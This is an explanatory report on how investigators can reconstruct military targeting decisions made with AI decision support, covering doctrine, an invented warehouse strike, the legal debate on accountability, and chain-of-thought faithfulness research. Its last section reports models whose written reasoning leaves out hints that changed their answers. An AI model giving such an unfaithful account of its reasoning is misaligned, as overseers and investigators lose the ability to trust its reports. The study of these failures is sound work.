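# Reconstructing military decisions made with AI decision support

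## How AI enters a military decision, and which steps can go missing

A military decision-support system is software that gives people analyses, rankings, recommendations or plans, while a person formally decides. Armed forces have used such tools since the 1970s, and many are simple. For example, a program that works out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed applies one formula, which anybody can check by hand. Newer systems learn from data. They pick out vehicles in satellite images, merge reports from many sources, rank possible targets and draft the briefing that a commander reads before approving an attack. They are not autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without human intervention.

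When an attack goes wrong, an investigator has to find the cause, a court may have to assign blame, and the commander needs to stop it happening again. A legislature may want to know whether the AI system should stay in service. All of them depend on reconstruction, which means establishing afterwards what information, inferences and judgments led to the decision, and who or what supplied each. The intermediate steps are usually the hardest to reconstruct. These include anything between the raw information and the final decision that shaped the outcome, such as a database entry, a score, a summary, a discarded option or an officer's judgment. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, reviewed systems reportedly used by the US, Ukraine, Russia and Israel. They found that without privileged access it was difficult to identify a system's precise role in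 any particular use of force.

RUSI, a British defence think tank, reports in *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* that US, Chinese, Russian, Ukrainian and British forces all use AI in targeting work. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran that began in February 2026, with AI tools helping to manage the data. That is an average of one target every 86 seconds, which gives some idea of how much an investigator would have to sort through. The figure does not measure how long anyone thought about each target, because planners had probably prepared many of the strikes well beforehand and several people can approve targets in parallel.

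US doctrine may also be reducing the human role. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, reports from internal documents seen by Bloomberg that in April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine that allows for more use of AI in designating targets. Wondrasek (2026), in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a post on a software company's blog, quotes the revision as including "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". If that quotation is accurate, some US systems will fall outside the definition of decision support, because a person will monitor them instead of making the decision.

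### From raw intelligence to an approved strike

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several countries' doctrines into four phases: setting objectives, developing targets and choosing the means of attack, carrying out the mission, and assessing its effect. The attack happens in the third phase, but the decision behind it can begin much earlier, while analysts are still drawing up target lists. US procedure before the 2026 revision used smaller steps, most of which produced a document.

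The process begins with the collection of satellite images, intercepted communications and reports from human sources. Analysts turn this material into database entries on places, people and equipment. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) allows only accounts with a special authority code to create, change or delete records in the controlled part of the Modernized Integrated Database, which holds US target records. Other users send proposed changes to the organisation responsible for the record. An investigator can therefore find the organisation responsible for a wrong entry, but the entry stays wrong until that organisation corrects it.

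A target nomination is a proposal to consider a particular person, object or place for attack. NATO defines a target more broadly than the United States does, so the same building may qualify under one doctrine and not the other. When US analysts nominate something for development, they open an electronic target folder, a set of linked web pages with the intelligence, planning data and legal information on it. Intelligence agencies such as the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency then vet the target by checking whether it performs the function described in the folder. According to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online*, the folder needs at least minimal entries on collateral damage, meaning unintended harm to civilians and their property, before vetting can begin. By 2018, though, US procedure treated vetting as optional. Commanders could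 request it for targets with a high risk of mistaken identity, but they did not have to follow the agencies' answer.

In a separate step called validation, a board usually checks each target against the commander's guidance, the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. Validated targets go on a target list, and schools, hospitals and other protected places belong on a no-strike list. An older guide, the U.S. Air Force's *USAF Intel Targeting Guide*, puts documentation under its own heading between validation and nomination and includes a sample worksheet. Specialists then match weapons to the target and estimate the collateral damage. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes a process in which a lawyer next tells the commander the consequences of various strikes. The commander receives a ranked list and a briefing on the reasons behind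 it, and approves, amends or rejects the list. After approval, units receive tasking orders. After the strike, analysts write a damage assessment and may recommend a second attack.

When a target may soon move, staff hurry through much of this process, spend far less time on coordination and approval, and presumably leave fewer written records. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) quotes the Pentagon's targeting manual, which warns that in extreme cases a failure of due diligence can lead to outcomes with "negative strategic repercussions for the United States and its allies".

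### From a mission to an order

Staff planning is broader than targeting because it covers how a force should carry out its whole mission. The Department of the Army's *Staff Organization and Operations* divides the work into seven steps: receiving the mission, analyzing it, developing courses of action, analyzing them, comparing them, approving one, and producing the order. Courses of action are the alternative plans that a staff prepares for its commander. During planning, the staff also sends warning orders, which are early notices that let subordinate units start preparing. Joint planning, which covers several services, follows nearly the same steps and adds an assessment of the plan at the end, according to the U.S. Army Sergeants Major Academy's *Introduction to the Joint Operation Planning Process (JOPP)*.

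This process produces many documents. In the *Campaign Planning Primer* (2010), mission analysis alone produces a risk assessment, a list of the information the commander most needs, a briefing, initial staff estimates, a restated mission and the commander's first planning guidance. Later steps add tables. *ATP 5-0.2-1*, an Army staff reference, includes a sample synchronization matrix, which sets out what each unit does at each stage of a plan, and a decision matrix, which scores the alternative plans against chosen criteria.

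The decision matrix is especially useful for reconstruction because it records the rejected plans and the reasons for rejecting them. But a staff can fill it in after the commander has already picked a favourite. An investigator who then trusted the matrix without checking it would be misled, even if no AI was involved.

### Where AI comes in

AI can now enter at almost any of these points. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) sorts military systems by task, and its list follows the path above quite closely. Image-recognition models find tanks, aircraft or buildings in sensor feeds. Data-fusion systems such as Palantir's MetaConstellation combine images, radar, intercepted calls and social-media posts into one picture. Palantir also claims that MetaConstellation users can ask it questions in plain English and set rules that trigger automatic alerts. Other software ranks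 courses of action. Large language models, which generate text, produce briefings and draft reports. The best-known targeting platforms (the US military's Palantir-built Maven Smart System and Israel's Gospel and Lavender) are systems of this kind.

Militaries may also use language models to rank targets. A US defence official said in March 2026 that staff might give a generative AI system a list of possible targets and ask which to strike first, with people vetting the result, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions* (2026). A model that drafts reports can easily be used to draft plans or legal notes too, but a draft legal note cannot replace a legal judgment. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* that a person who relies on one system's output alone to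 judge whether a target is lawful is unlikely to meet the duty to assess all available information.

The biggest change for an investigator is that AI can merge several steps into one output. The ICRC contrasts a system that labels a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle with one that reports, at 85 per cent confidence, an enemy battle tank that poses a threat, and recommends long-range artillery. The second output combines an identification, a judgment about whose tank it is, an estimate of danger and a choice of weapon. When different people did those jobs, each could leave a note or raise an objection. With one merged output, the user may be deciding only whether to rely on the system. That decision is a weak safeguard because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution against taking the word "support" at face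 value, since some of these tools diminish the human role.

Speed also removes steps. The ICRC cites a 2003 trial in which a planning tool cut the work on courses of action from 16 hours to 20 minutes. Officers argued and wrote things down during those hours, though some of the work was surely drudgery.

### A score and a written explanation

An image classifier turns the pixels of a picture into one raw number for each category it can recognise. It then usually converts the raw numbers z into scores p between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, using the formula pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ). With two categories, "warehouse" and "other building", a score of 0.88 for "warehouse" means that its raw number is about 2 higher than the other. This indicates that the picture resembles the training pictures that people had labelled as warehouses. The score can be read as a probability only if testing has shown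 that, in pictures like those from the current war, about 88 in 100 buildings that score around 0.88 really are warehouses. Because these categories don't distinguish between military and civilian warehouses, a grocery chain's depot may score as high as an army's.

A language model generates text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the request and the text so far. Many models write out working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This working can influence the answer, but the calculation that selects each word runs through billions of internal numbers that never appear in the text. The working may therefore omit what settled the answer or include a reason that played no part in it. Researchers use the word faithfulness for the degree to which a stated explanation reports what determined the output. Explanations that the model or a separate tool produces after the output may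 also be unfaithful.

A paragraph of AI-generated reasoning looks like an analyst's memo, so a busy reader can easily treat it as one, while a bare score such as 0.88 is unlikely to be mistaken for an explanation.

### An invented case: the warehouse

Eleven years ago an analyst listed a warehouse on the edge of a town as an army supply depot in a target database. This morning a satellite photographed it, and a classifier labeled the building "warehouse" with a score of 0.88. Ranking software combined that score with the old entry and the commander's priorities, scored the nomination 0.91 and put it near the top of the day's list. A language model condensed the target folder into four lines: the site is a military supply depot; fresh imagery confirms military activity; expected civilian harm is low; destroying it would help cut enemy supplies. The reviewing officer approved the target in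 two minutes.

| What the reviewer saw | What the reviewer did not see |
|---|---|
| A fresh image with trucks at the loading doors | Who owned the trucks, and an analyst's spoken remark that they looked commercial |
| The label "military supply depot" | The age of the database entry, its original source, and the fact that nobody had rechecked it |
| A ranking score of 0.91 | The figures behind the score and the weight of each |
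| A four-line summary | The rest of the folder, including a report that a food distributor had leased the building |
| A place near the top of the list | The nominations that the software ranked lower, and why |

The 0.91 is a combined score, not a 91 per cent chance that the warehouse holds army supplies. Suppose the software gives half the weight to the image match (0.88), three tenths to the database entry (0.95) and two tenths to the fit with the commander's priorities (0.92). The sum is 0.44 + 0.285 + 0.184, or about 0.91. If the software had marked the entry down to 0.35 because of its age, the total would have been about 0.73, and the warehouse might never have reached the officer's screen. The officer may still have been right about the building, but the score and the summary are not enough to determine that.

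### Five ways to lose a step

Nobody rechecked the database entry, so an investigator would find no record of a check, and better logging would not have helped. The remedy is a rule that someone must recheck entries above a certain age, or software that blocks approval until they have. Such omissions are common. According to the Army handbook *Military Decisionmaking Process*, planning time is often extremely limited, in both operations and training, and units then often leave out steps. Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, introduced another handbook that was meant to reverse "negative" trends in planning exercises.

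The analyst made the remark about the trucks, but nobody wrote it down. Interviews might recover it if the analyst remembers it and is willing to talk. An audit trail, a time-ordered record of inputs, system outputs and human actions that others can check, is more dependable. It has to be in place before the strike, and it has to let people record their doubts as well as log what they click.

Some records exist but explain very little. The image classifier may have saved every number from its internal calculation, perhaps millions of them, but no officer or judge could find a reason by reading the file. The ICRC points out that people write the assumptions into a rule-based program, whereas a learning system can form its own from data. Storing more numbers would not help, so investigators need simpler models, tools that convert the numbers into terms people can understand, or experiments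 on the system, such as painting out the trucks in an image and checking whether the score falls.

The second line of the summary fails differently, because anyone can read it but it is wrong. The image showed trucks at a warehouse, but the line describes it as fresh imagery confirming military activity. This error may well mislead an investigator more than a blank would, because the file looks complete. The remedy is to compare the text with its sources, which requires provenance, a record of where each piece of information came from, how old it is and what people or programs did to it. If each line had linked to a dated source, a reviewer could have caught the error before approving the strike.

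Finally, somebody may hold an accurate, readable record and refuse to hand it over. The company that built the ranking software may treat its weights as a trade secret, and the military may classify the target folder. Engineers can do little about this. Getting the record requires contracts that guarantee access, investigators with security clearance, or a court or legislature with the power to compel disclosure. Even then, the record may be inaccurate. A court that obtains the four-line summary still has a false account of the image, and will need the image itself to discover the error.

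## The argument over whether hidden steps defeat accountability

How much a missing step matters depends on what someone has to prove. A prosecutor has to show what particular people knew and what they did about it. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether AI with unreadable workings makes this impossible, partly because they have different legal duties in mind.

### What an attacker must do

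Most of the written rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law. Article 57 imposes duties on everyone who plans or decides on an attack, so it can apply to staff officers as well as the commander who approves it.

These people must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. A building qualifies only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An army depot that closed ten years ago therefore doesn't qualify, unless the army means to use it again. If a building is of a kind that normally serves civilian purposes and its use remains in doubt, the attacker must presume it is civilian. "Feasible" means practically possible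 in the circumstances. Staff have time to check a warehouse far more thoroughly than a missile launcher that may drive off in ten minutes.

Attackers must also choose weapons, timing and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible, and must cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. There is no formula for this comparison, because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. The attacker must also estimate both before the strike, so its result, including how many civilians it killed, does not settle whether it was lawful.

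### What the commander knew and could have known

Courts judge these forecasts on the information reasonably available at the time. Lawyers call this the Rendulic rule, after Lothar Rendulic, a German general. His troops devastated and emptied much of northern Norway in late 1944 and early 1945 to slow a Soviet advance that never came. The Lieber Institute's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (2023) recounts that a US tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge in 1948 because the judges thought it wrong to use hindsight. Piątkowski's *The Rendulic Rule and the Law of Aerial Warfare* (2013) applies the rule to air attacks, where commanders often have to trust intelligence that may later prove outdated or false, such as the eleven-year-old entry on the warehouse.

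The rule excuses an honest mistake only if a reasonable commander could have held the same belief. A commander can also be at fault for missing information that a reasonable effort would have turned up. The Nuremberg judges applied a similar test to subordinates. In the text of the judgment that the ICRC reproduces, subordinates who obey an illegal order escape guilt only if they did not know it was illegal and could not reasonably have been expected to know.

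Judging people by what they knew at the time makes records from that time more valuable. Without them, a court has little except the commander's own account. In the Rendulic case, for example, documents that researchers found decades later cast serious doubt on whether the general believed the devastation was necessary.

### Investigation and command responsibility

States must investigate war crimes that their own forces may have committed, and prosecute where the evidence supports it. At first, the only evidence may be a ruined building and a list of the dead. Investigators need to find out what information the people who approved the attack had before they can tell an excusable error from a crime. Many armed forces also investigate civilian harm as a matter of policy, even when no one suspects a crime.

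Commanders can be guilty through their own decisions or by failing to control others. Major William Parks compared war crimes trials to work out what the law requires of commanders in preventing, investigating, reporting and prosecuting such crimes. The modern law of command responsibility applies to a commander who had effective control over the people who committed a crime, knew or should have known about it, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. Software cannot commit a war crime, so a commander is liable under this doctrine only if a subordinate committed one.

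Criminal courts usually require more than carelessness. The statute of the International Criminal Court, for example, makes a disproportionate attack a crime only if the attacker knew that the civilian harm would be clearly excessive. Some other courts have accepted recklessness for some crimes. A careless officer may still face military discipline, and a state can be responsible for an unlawful attack even if no individual is guilty.

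| Legal question | What a reconstruction has to establish |
|---|---|
| Did the attackers verify the target? | The evidence of current military use, its age, and the checks that staff had time to make |
| Was the expected harm excessive? | The harm and the advantage that the commander expected, and the basis for each estimate |
| Was the approver's belief reasonable? | What the approver saw, what else was within reach, and what the approver knew about the system's weaknesses |
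| Did anyone act with intent or recklessness? | The warnings and doubts that reached each person, and what that person did next |
| Did a superior fail to act? | What the superior knew about subordinates' conduct, and the steps the superior took |

Most of these facts concern people, and an investigator could establish them without examining the inside of a neural network. Facts such as "the basis for each estimate" are harder to establish when software produced the estimate, because the basis may be inside the software.

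### The case that hidden inference defeats accountability

Scott Sullivan, a professor at West Point, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) that hidden steps defeat accountability. Legal systems rely on people giving reasons. A police officer has to state the grounds for an arrest, and a judge explains a ruling in writing. In war, too, the legality of an attack often depends on whether the explanation for it is sound. A commander who approves a system's output without knowing its basis can offer little explanation.

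The problem begins when forces identify a target. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, but international law has no agreed definition of direct participation. Under a US naval handbook that Sullivan quotes, forces must decide honestly from all the relevant facts available. If a system flags a man because of a pattern in his phone calls and journeys, and the officer sees only the flag, the officer may honestly believe the system but has not weighed any facts about the man. If the man turns out to have been a taxi driver, the officer cannot say which facts seemed to justify the attack.

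Sullivan worries more about proportionality. Germany has stated that abstract calculations of military advantage are not possible, and Canada holds that commanders need an honest and reasonable expectation of what an attack will contribute. If ranking software has already weighed civilian harm against military value, a commander may approve the result without knowing that it did so.

For years, US forces used a non-combatant casualty cut-off value, which set how many civilian deaths a commander could accept in a planned strike without a superior's approval. The Pentagon intended the number only to settle who had to approve a strike. Critics argued that it also shaped commanders' sense of how many deaths were acceptable, and by 2018 US doctrine no longer included it. But the cut-off was at least in writing, so an investigator could look it up and ask whether it had replaced the commander's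 judgment. A model trained on past targeting decisions could learn a similar trade-off that nobody had written down.

Hidden steps also make guilt harder to prove. Prosecutors carry the burden of proof, so gaps in the evidence usually help the accused. The approver can point to the system's good record, the developer never chose the target, and the analyst who wrote the database entry years ago was not planning an attack. The Harvard law lecturer Bonnie Docherty sees difficulty in holding people accountable "for the unpredictable actions of a machine they cannot understand", according to the Irish Examiner's preview of her evidence on autonomous weapons, *International treaty to curb military use of AI 'urgent and essential'*. *The Rendulic 'Rule'* (2010) describes the threat of a war crimes charge as the chief means of getting people to observe the law of war, and that threat presumably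 deters less if prosecutors can't carry it out.

A person's formal approval may do little for accountability if software has already narrowed the choice. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) studied the reported use of such systems by Israel's military. They argue that software is increasingly used to help identify, select and nominate targets, and that this can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions with legal significance. On this view, an investigation needs to start with the steps that led to the approval.

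In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group ARI concedes that older automated weapons caused tragic accidents but calls their logic "retrospectively legible", meaning that investigators could work out afterwards why they failed. ARI contrasts them with modern systems, which developers train rather than program. The contrast is real, but many decision-support systems combine trained and programmed parts. In the warehouse case, a trained classifier supplied one number to an ordinary weighted sum.

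Sullivan's argument is most convincing about the moment of approval. Sullivan also claims that a proportionality assessment by a black-box system is only marginally easier to examine afterwards, but offers no evidence for this. An investigator has months, while the person approving has minutes, and can call experts and other witnesses. The investigator may also have a saved copy of the model to experiment on. Finding out how much these advantages help would take empirical evidence as well as legal argument.

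### The case that it does not

The usual reply is that a human made the final decision, and that the law judges that decision. A court can ask whether the person had good reasons to rely on the system. Pilots already use radar without being expected to explain its mathematics, and commanders use informants whose thoughts they cannot inspect. The US government takes a similar position on autonomous weapons. In March 2026, its delegation to UN talks rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. An officer can show good faith without understanding a neural network, but will find it harder to show care after checking nothing.

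The philosopher Nathan Wood (2024) adds in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that people are opaque too. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing by a pet dog, including sniffing because there may be food and sniffing because there certainly is. Wood cannot put some of the cues into words, and a stranger given a full written description would still mostly see a dog sniffing. Armies have long used dogs in combat by relying on handlers who learn when a dog is reliable and when it is likely to misbehave, and Wood thinks it reasonable to hold the handler responsible for mistakes. Wood argues that safe use depends on whether the handler can predict the system, and that long practice with it teaches more than explanations do.

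Explanations can even do harm. Wood points out that a short one may leave out the factor that went wrong, while nobody has time to read a long one in combat. Commanders may also assume that anyone with general training can operate any system that explains itself, or treat explainability as a formality to complete before deployment. Wood also gives an example of a deadly failure that opacity did not cause. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, which Wood blames on poor teamwork between people and systems, and between units.

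This argument has several limits. Wood writes mainly about autonomous weapons and assumes that everyone involved is acting in good faith, which an investigator of a suspected crime cannot assume. The dog handler also watches one animal for years, whereas a targeting officer may see only the combined output of several models that engineers keep updating. Human opacity also differs somewhat from machine opacity because, although an analyst's account of a hunch may be partly invented, a lawyer can cross-examine the analyst, compare the account with other testimony and seek punishment for a lie.

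Wood also accepts that explanations help designers and troubleshooters, including after a system has made a mistake. An investigator is in much the same position as a troubleshooter. One can therefore agree with Wood that the approving officer needs training more than explanations, and still demand that the system keep enough information for someone to explain its output later.

The argument from reliability has a different weakness. Suppose tests show that 95 per cent of a system's nominations are correct, and a staff receives 1,000 of them. About 50 will be wrong, and the test result doesn't show which ones. An officer could reasonably use the system to decide what to look at first, but the duty to verify applies to each target, so the officer still needs evidence about each one. Human analysts also make mistakes, and if they make more than the software does, refusing to use it could lead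 to more civilian deaths. This is a serious argument for opaque systems. Many AI researchers believe that the most accurate models tend to be the hardest to explain, though Sullivan doubts that black-box models always perform better.

Reliability is also much easier to test for descriptions than for plans. An investigator can find out whether a building was a warehouse, but may never find out whether a rejected course of action would have gone better. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, argues that checks on a system's data and past performance can justify trusting it to describe current conditions, as in targeting or logistics. These checks help least with plans, predictions and assessments of what an enemy intends. People may still dispute those after the event, since a plan that failed may have been the best one available.

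Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, defend the use of opaque systems more cautiously. They think a commander's default should be not to deploy one. They treat judgment as a limited resource that fatigue and overload use up, and describe a commander who can manage the present threat but could not cope if the enemy opened another front. If simpler software and other people cannot relieve her enough, she may be right to hand some of the work to an opaque system, within limits she sets. They hold that responsibility may then shift between people but never disappears.

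This gives an investigator useful things to look for, such as the commander's workload, her training on the system and the alternatives she had. But Wood and Rebera also hold that good judgment involves a sensitivity to circumstances that no set of rules can capture. If so, the commander may be unable to explain fully why she trusted the system, and an investigator will struggle to distinguish a trained intuition from a lucky guess. Wood and Rebera do not resolve this difficulty, though her record in earlier cases and exercises would help if somebody kept it.

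Defenders of these systems can also argue that software may leave better records than a human staff did. A program can save what appeared on the screen, which version of the model was running, and when the officer opened a file and clicked "approve". Nobody could do the same for a conversation around a map table. I don't expect such a log to capture what the officer was thinking, though, and its value depends on someone keeping the model as well. Wood and Rebera note that engineers may retrain a system within weeks or months, before anyone has fully reviewed the old version.

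### The hearing of September 2026

On 16 September 2026, five witnesses discussed these questions in Washington at *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a hearing held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives. Oliverio (2026) reported the main exchanges in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

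Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, disputed the argument that relies on a human making the final decision: "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." Mysyshyn said that the person approving often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation, and cited Ukraine, where AI has cut the time for some decisions from hours to minutes. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that this speed can make it difficult for investigators to determine whether meaningful human discernment took place before a strike.

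Joseph Chapa, a former military officer who studies military ethics, wanted policymakers to focus less on how autonomous a system is and more on whether it relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. Chapa said that small changes in a statistical system's inputs can produce very different outputs, and that it can be difficult to reconstruct how the more complex systems reached a recommendation. In a book published the same year, Chapa (2026) presents AI as a potential remedy for the uncertainty of war, but warns that careless use of machine learning can make people overconfident.

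Mysyshyn and Chapa described separate problems. A perfectly transparent system would not help an officer who has ten seconds to use it, and an officer with plenty of time could still face a recommendation that nobody can trace. Their testimony is expert opinion, and tests are needed to show how large the effects are in practice for Chapa's claims about unstable outputs and difficult reconstruction. The witnesses came from universities, research institutes and human rights groups. None came from the Defense Department, which knows what its own systems record. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026), published some weeks later, considers what legislators should ask the department's officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians.

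### Both cases applied to the warehouse

Suppose the warehouse turns out to have held only food. The officer approved the strike after two minutes, without reading the report of the food distributor's lease in the target folder, even though the building could not move. If the officer could have opened the folder, reading the report was surely feasible. An access log would be enough to establish that the officer never did. Nobody would need to know how the image classifier works, and it correctly identified the building as a warehouse.

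The ranking score would not be much of an obstacle either. Its weights were fixed, so an investigator who obtained them could calculate how much the old database entry had added. These facts favor the view that hidden inference does not defeat accountability. The victims' families might still be disappointed, because the officer appears to have been careless, which could justify discipline but probably not a war crime conviction. If a superior had told officers to spend no more than two minutes on each target, the investigation should turn to whether that superior had met their own duty to take feasible precautions.

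The file is much weaker on proportionality. The officer read in a language model's summary of the folder that expected civilian harm was low. An investigator could again read the folder itself to find out whether there was an original estimate, what kind of depot it assumed, and whether it covered the loss of the town's food as well as deaths from the blast. If there was no estimate, or if it assumed an army depot, the officer had no sound basis for the comparison that the law requires.

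In a version of this case with one fact changed, a single trained model reads the entire folder, including the lease, and returns "military supply depot, strike recommended". The officer knows that the model has done well in tests and has read everything, so it might well be reasonable for the officer to believe the result. But the model may have disregarded the lease, or it may have picked up a sign that the distributor was supplying the army. The officer cannot tell which, and only the second would be a good reason to go ahead. Sullivan's objection is much stronger in a case like this, because the most important judgment about the building took place inside the model, and no person made it.

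The human check is also weak here because army supply trucks and a grocer's trucks can look the same from above. Wood and Rebera give the example of a system that flags an unarmed person as a threat, after which a human watches the footage, sees no weapon and prevents a tragedy. The warehouse officer could not have caught the error that way. If a rule required the officer to read any evidence against the target, a person would see the lease and a court would have a human judgment to assess. Without such a rule, an investigator who wants to know how the model treated the lease has to ask it for its reasons or experiment on a saved copy of the model.

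## Tests of whether a model's written reasoning shows what decided its answer

Suppose the model that read the warehouse folder and recommended a strike had also written out its reasoning. An investigator would start with that text. It might include the trucks and the database entry as evidence, along with a claim that the food distributor's lease had probably lapsed. This reasoning could sound sensible even if it had no effect on the recommendation.

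Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful in two main ways. They plant a hint in the request and check whether the reasoning mentions it, or they remove or corrupt part of the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. They have run these tests on exam questions, maths problems and film reviews, but not on a fielded military system, so the percentages do not apply directly to Maven or any other targeting platform.

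### The path from prompt to answer

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, picture a model's work as a path from the prompt (P) to the chain of thought (C) to the answer (A). If the reasoning is faithful, everything in the prompt that affects the answer passes through the text:

P → C → A

If it is unfaithful, some information takes a shortcut, P → A, and somebody who reads only the reasoning never sees it.

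They set three conditions for faithful reasoning:

- **Sufficiency:** a reader could predict the answer from the reasoning alone. In symbols, the remaining uncertainty H(A | C) is low.
- **Completeness:** once a reader has the reasoning, the prompt gives almost no further help in predicting the answer, so I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
- **Necessity:** changing the reasoning changes the answer. Only an experiment can establish this, because a text can match the answer perfectly and still have had no influence on it.

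Here is a small invented example. A model reviews 200 warehouse folders that differ in only one respect: 100 of them contain an old database entry that lists the building as an army depot. The model answers "military" for 90 of the folders with the entry and for 10 of those without it. In every case its reasoning consists of the same sentence about trucks at the loading doors. Somebody who reads only that sentence has no idea which answer to expect, since 100 of the 200 answers are "military". This is 1 bit of uncertainty, the same as for a coin toss. Somebody who also knows whether the folder contains the entry can guess correctly 90 per cent of the time, which leaves an uncertainty of

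−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

The reasoning therefore leaves out 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about the answer, and an investigator who relied on it would attribute the answer to the trucks.

Now suppose the model cites the entry whenever the folder contains it. Reading the reasoning alone reduces the uncertainty about the answer to 0.47 bits, and reading the folder as well doesn't reduce it further, so the reasoning is complete. It may still be unnecessary. If a researcher deletes the sentence about the entry and the model still answers "military" 90 times in 100, the model must be taking the entry directly from the folder. The sentence had no effect on the answer, but it would have pointed an investigator to the right cause. Completeness therefore matters more than necessity for reconstruction, although complete reasoning can also include reasons that didn't affect the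 answer.

Real reasoning varies far more than this, so researchers have to estimate these quantities. Jia and colleagues checked their estimates on two open models, using questions where a hint had changed the answer. As rated by four judge models, the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4 per cent of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. Most of the estimates ranked the two models in this order, but one estimate of necessity reversed it. The check is weak evidence because it covered only two models. The estimates that worked best require the model's weights, so an investigator could use them only on a saved copy.

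### Planted hints

The hint test dates from 2023, when Turpin and colleagues showed that a hint in the prompt, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, could change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hint to exam questions. When a hint changed the answer, its influence was explicit in the reasoning 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

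Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 models whose weights are public. Each model first answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint. It then answered every question again with each of the six hints, all of which pointed to the same wrong option. This made 41,832 runs. One hint attributed the wrong answer to a Stanford professor, another to the model itself in an earlier conversation, and another to an answer key that somebody had accessed without authorisation. If the model switched to the hinted option, Young counted the answer as influenced, and then calculated

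faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers.

The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with model size. It varied greatly with the kind of hint. The reasoning acknowledged the stolen answer key in 79.4 per cent of influenced cases, the professor's opinion in 53.9 per cent, and the model's own supposed earlier answer in 35.5 per cent.

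This result is awkward for military use because a request to assess a target may well contain a senior officer's opinion or an earlier assessment of the same site. These resemble the two hints that were least often acknowledged in the written reasoning.

Young's rates for DeepSeek-R1 are much higher than the 39 per cent from 2025, probably in part because the hints were more explicit. The judging method also makes a large difference. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 influenced answers. A search for telltale phrases rated 74.4 per cent of them faithful. The same search, with a panel of three language models deciding the unclear cases, gave 82.6 per cent. A single stricter judge, Claude Sonnet 4, gave 69.7 per cent.

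Most of the disagreement was over whether mentioning the hint was enough for the reasoning to count as faithful. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the panel method rated 97.3 per cent of cases faithful and the stricter judge 53.9 per cent. A model might note what the professor thought and then give several arguments of its own for the same option. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, whereas the stricter judge's test is whether the answer depended on the professor's opinion. An investigator with a single text would face the same ambiguity.

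Even the ranking of the models depended on the judge. Qwen3.5-27B came first under the panel method and seventh under the stricter judge. *Lie to Me* describes the relative rankings as stable, which is hard to reconcile with that difference. I trust the broad finding that models often leave out what influenced them, but I put little weight on any one model's score.

Hint tests also detect only the influences that a researcher thought to plant. A real target folder contains hundreds of details, and an investigator may not know which of them to suspect. The investigator has a good lead if the reasoning cites the old database entry as grounds for the recommendation, but cannot rule out the entry's influence if the reasoning never mentions it.

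### What the user gets to see

An investigator might have any of three texts. The first is the raw reasoning, which is the model's full chain of thought. The second is a summary of that reasoning, usually written by another model, which the provider may show the user instead. The third is the final answer, which somebody pastes into a briefing or target folder.

Young also searched the raw reasoning and the final answers separately for hint-related keywords, which appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6 per cent of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0 per cent and zero. Keyword counts are crude, and Young's interpretation that the models suppress what they have recognised goes beyond the evidence. The prompt told each model to select exactly one answer, so a short reply with no explanation was a reasonable way to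 comply. Anyone who kept only the final answers would still have lost most of the evidence about the hints.

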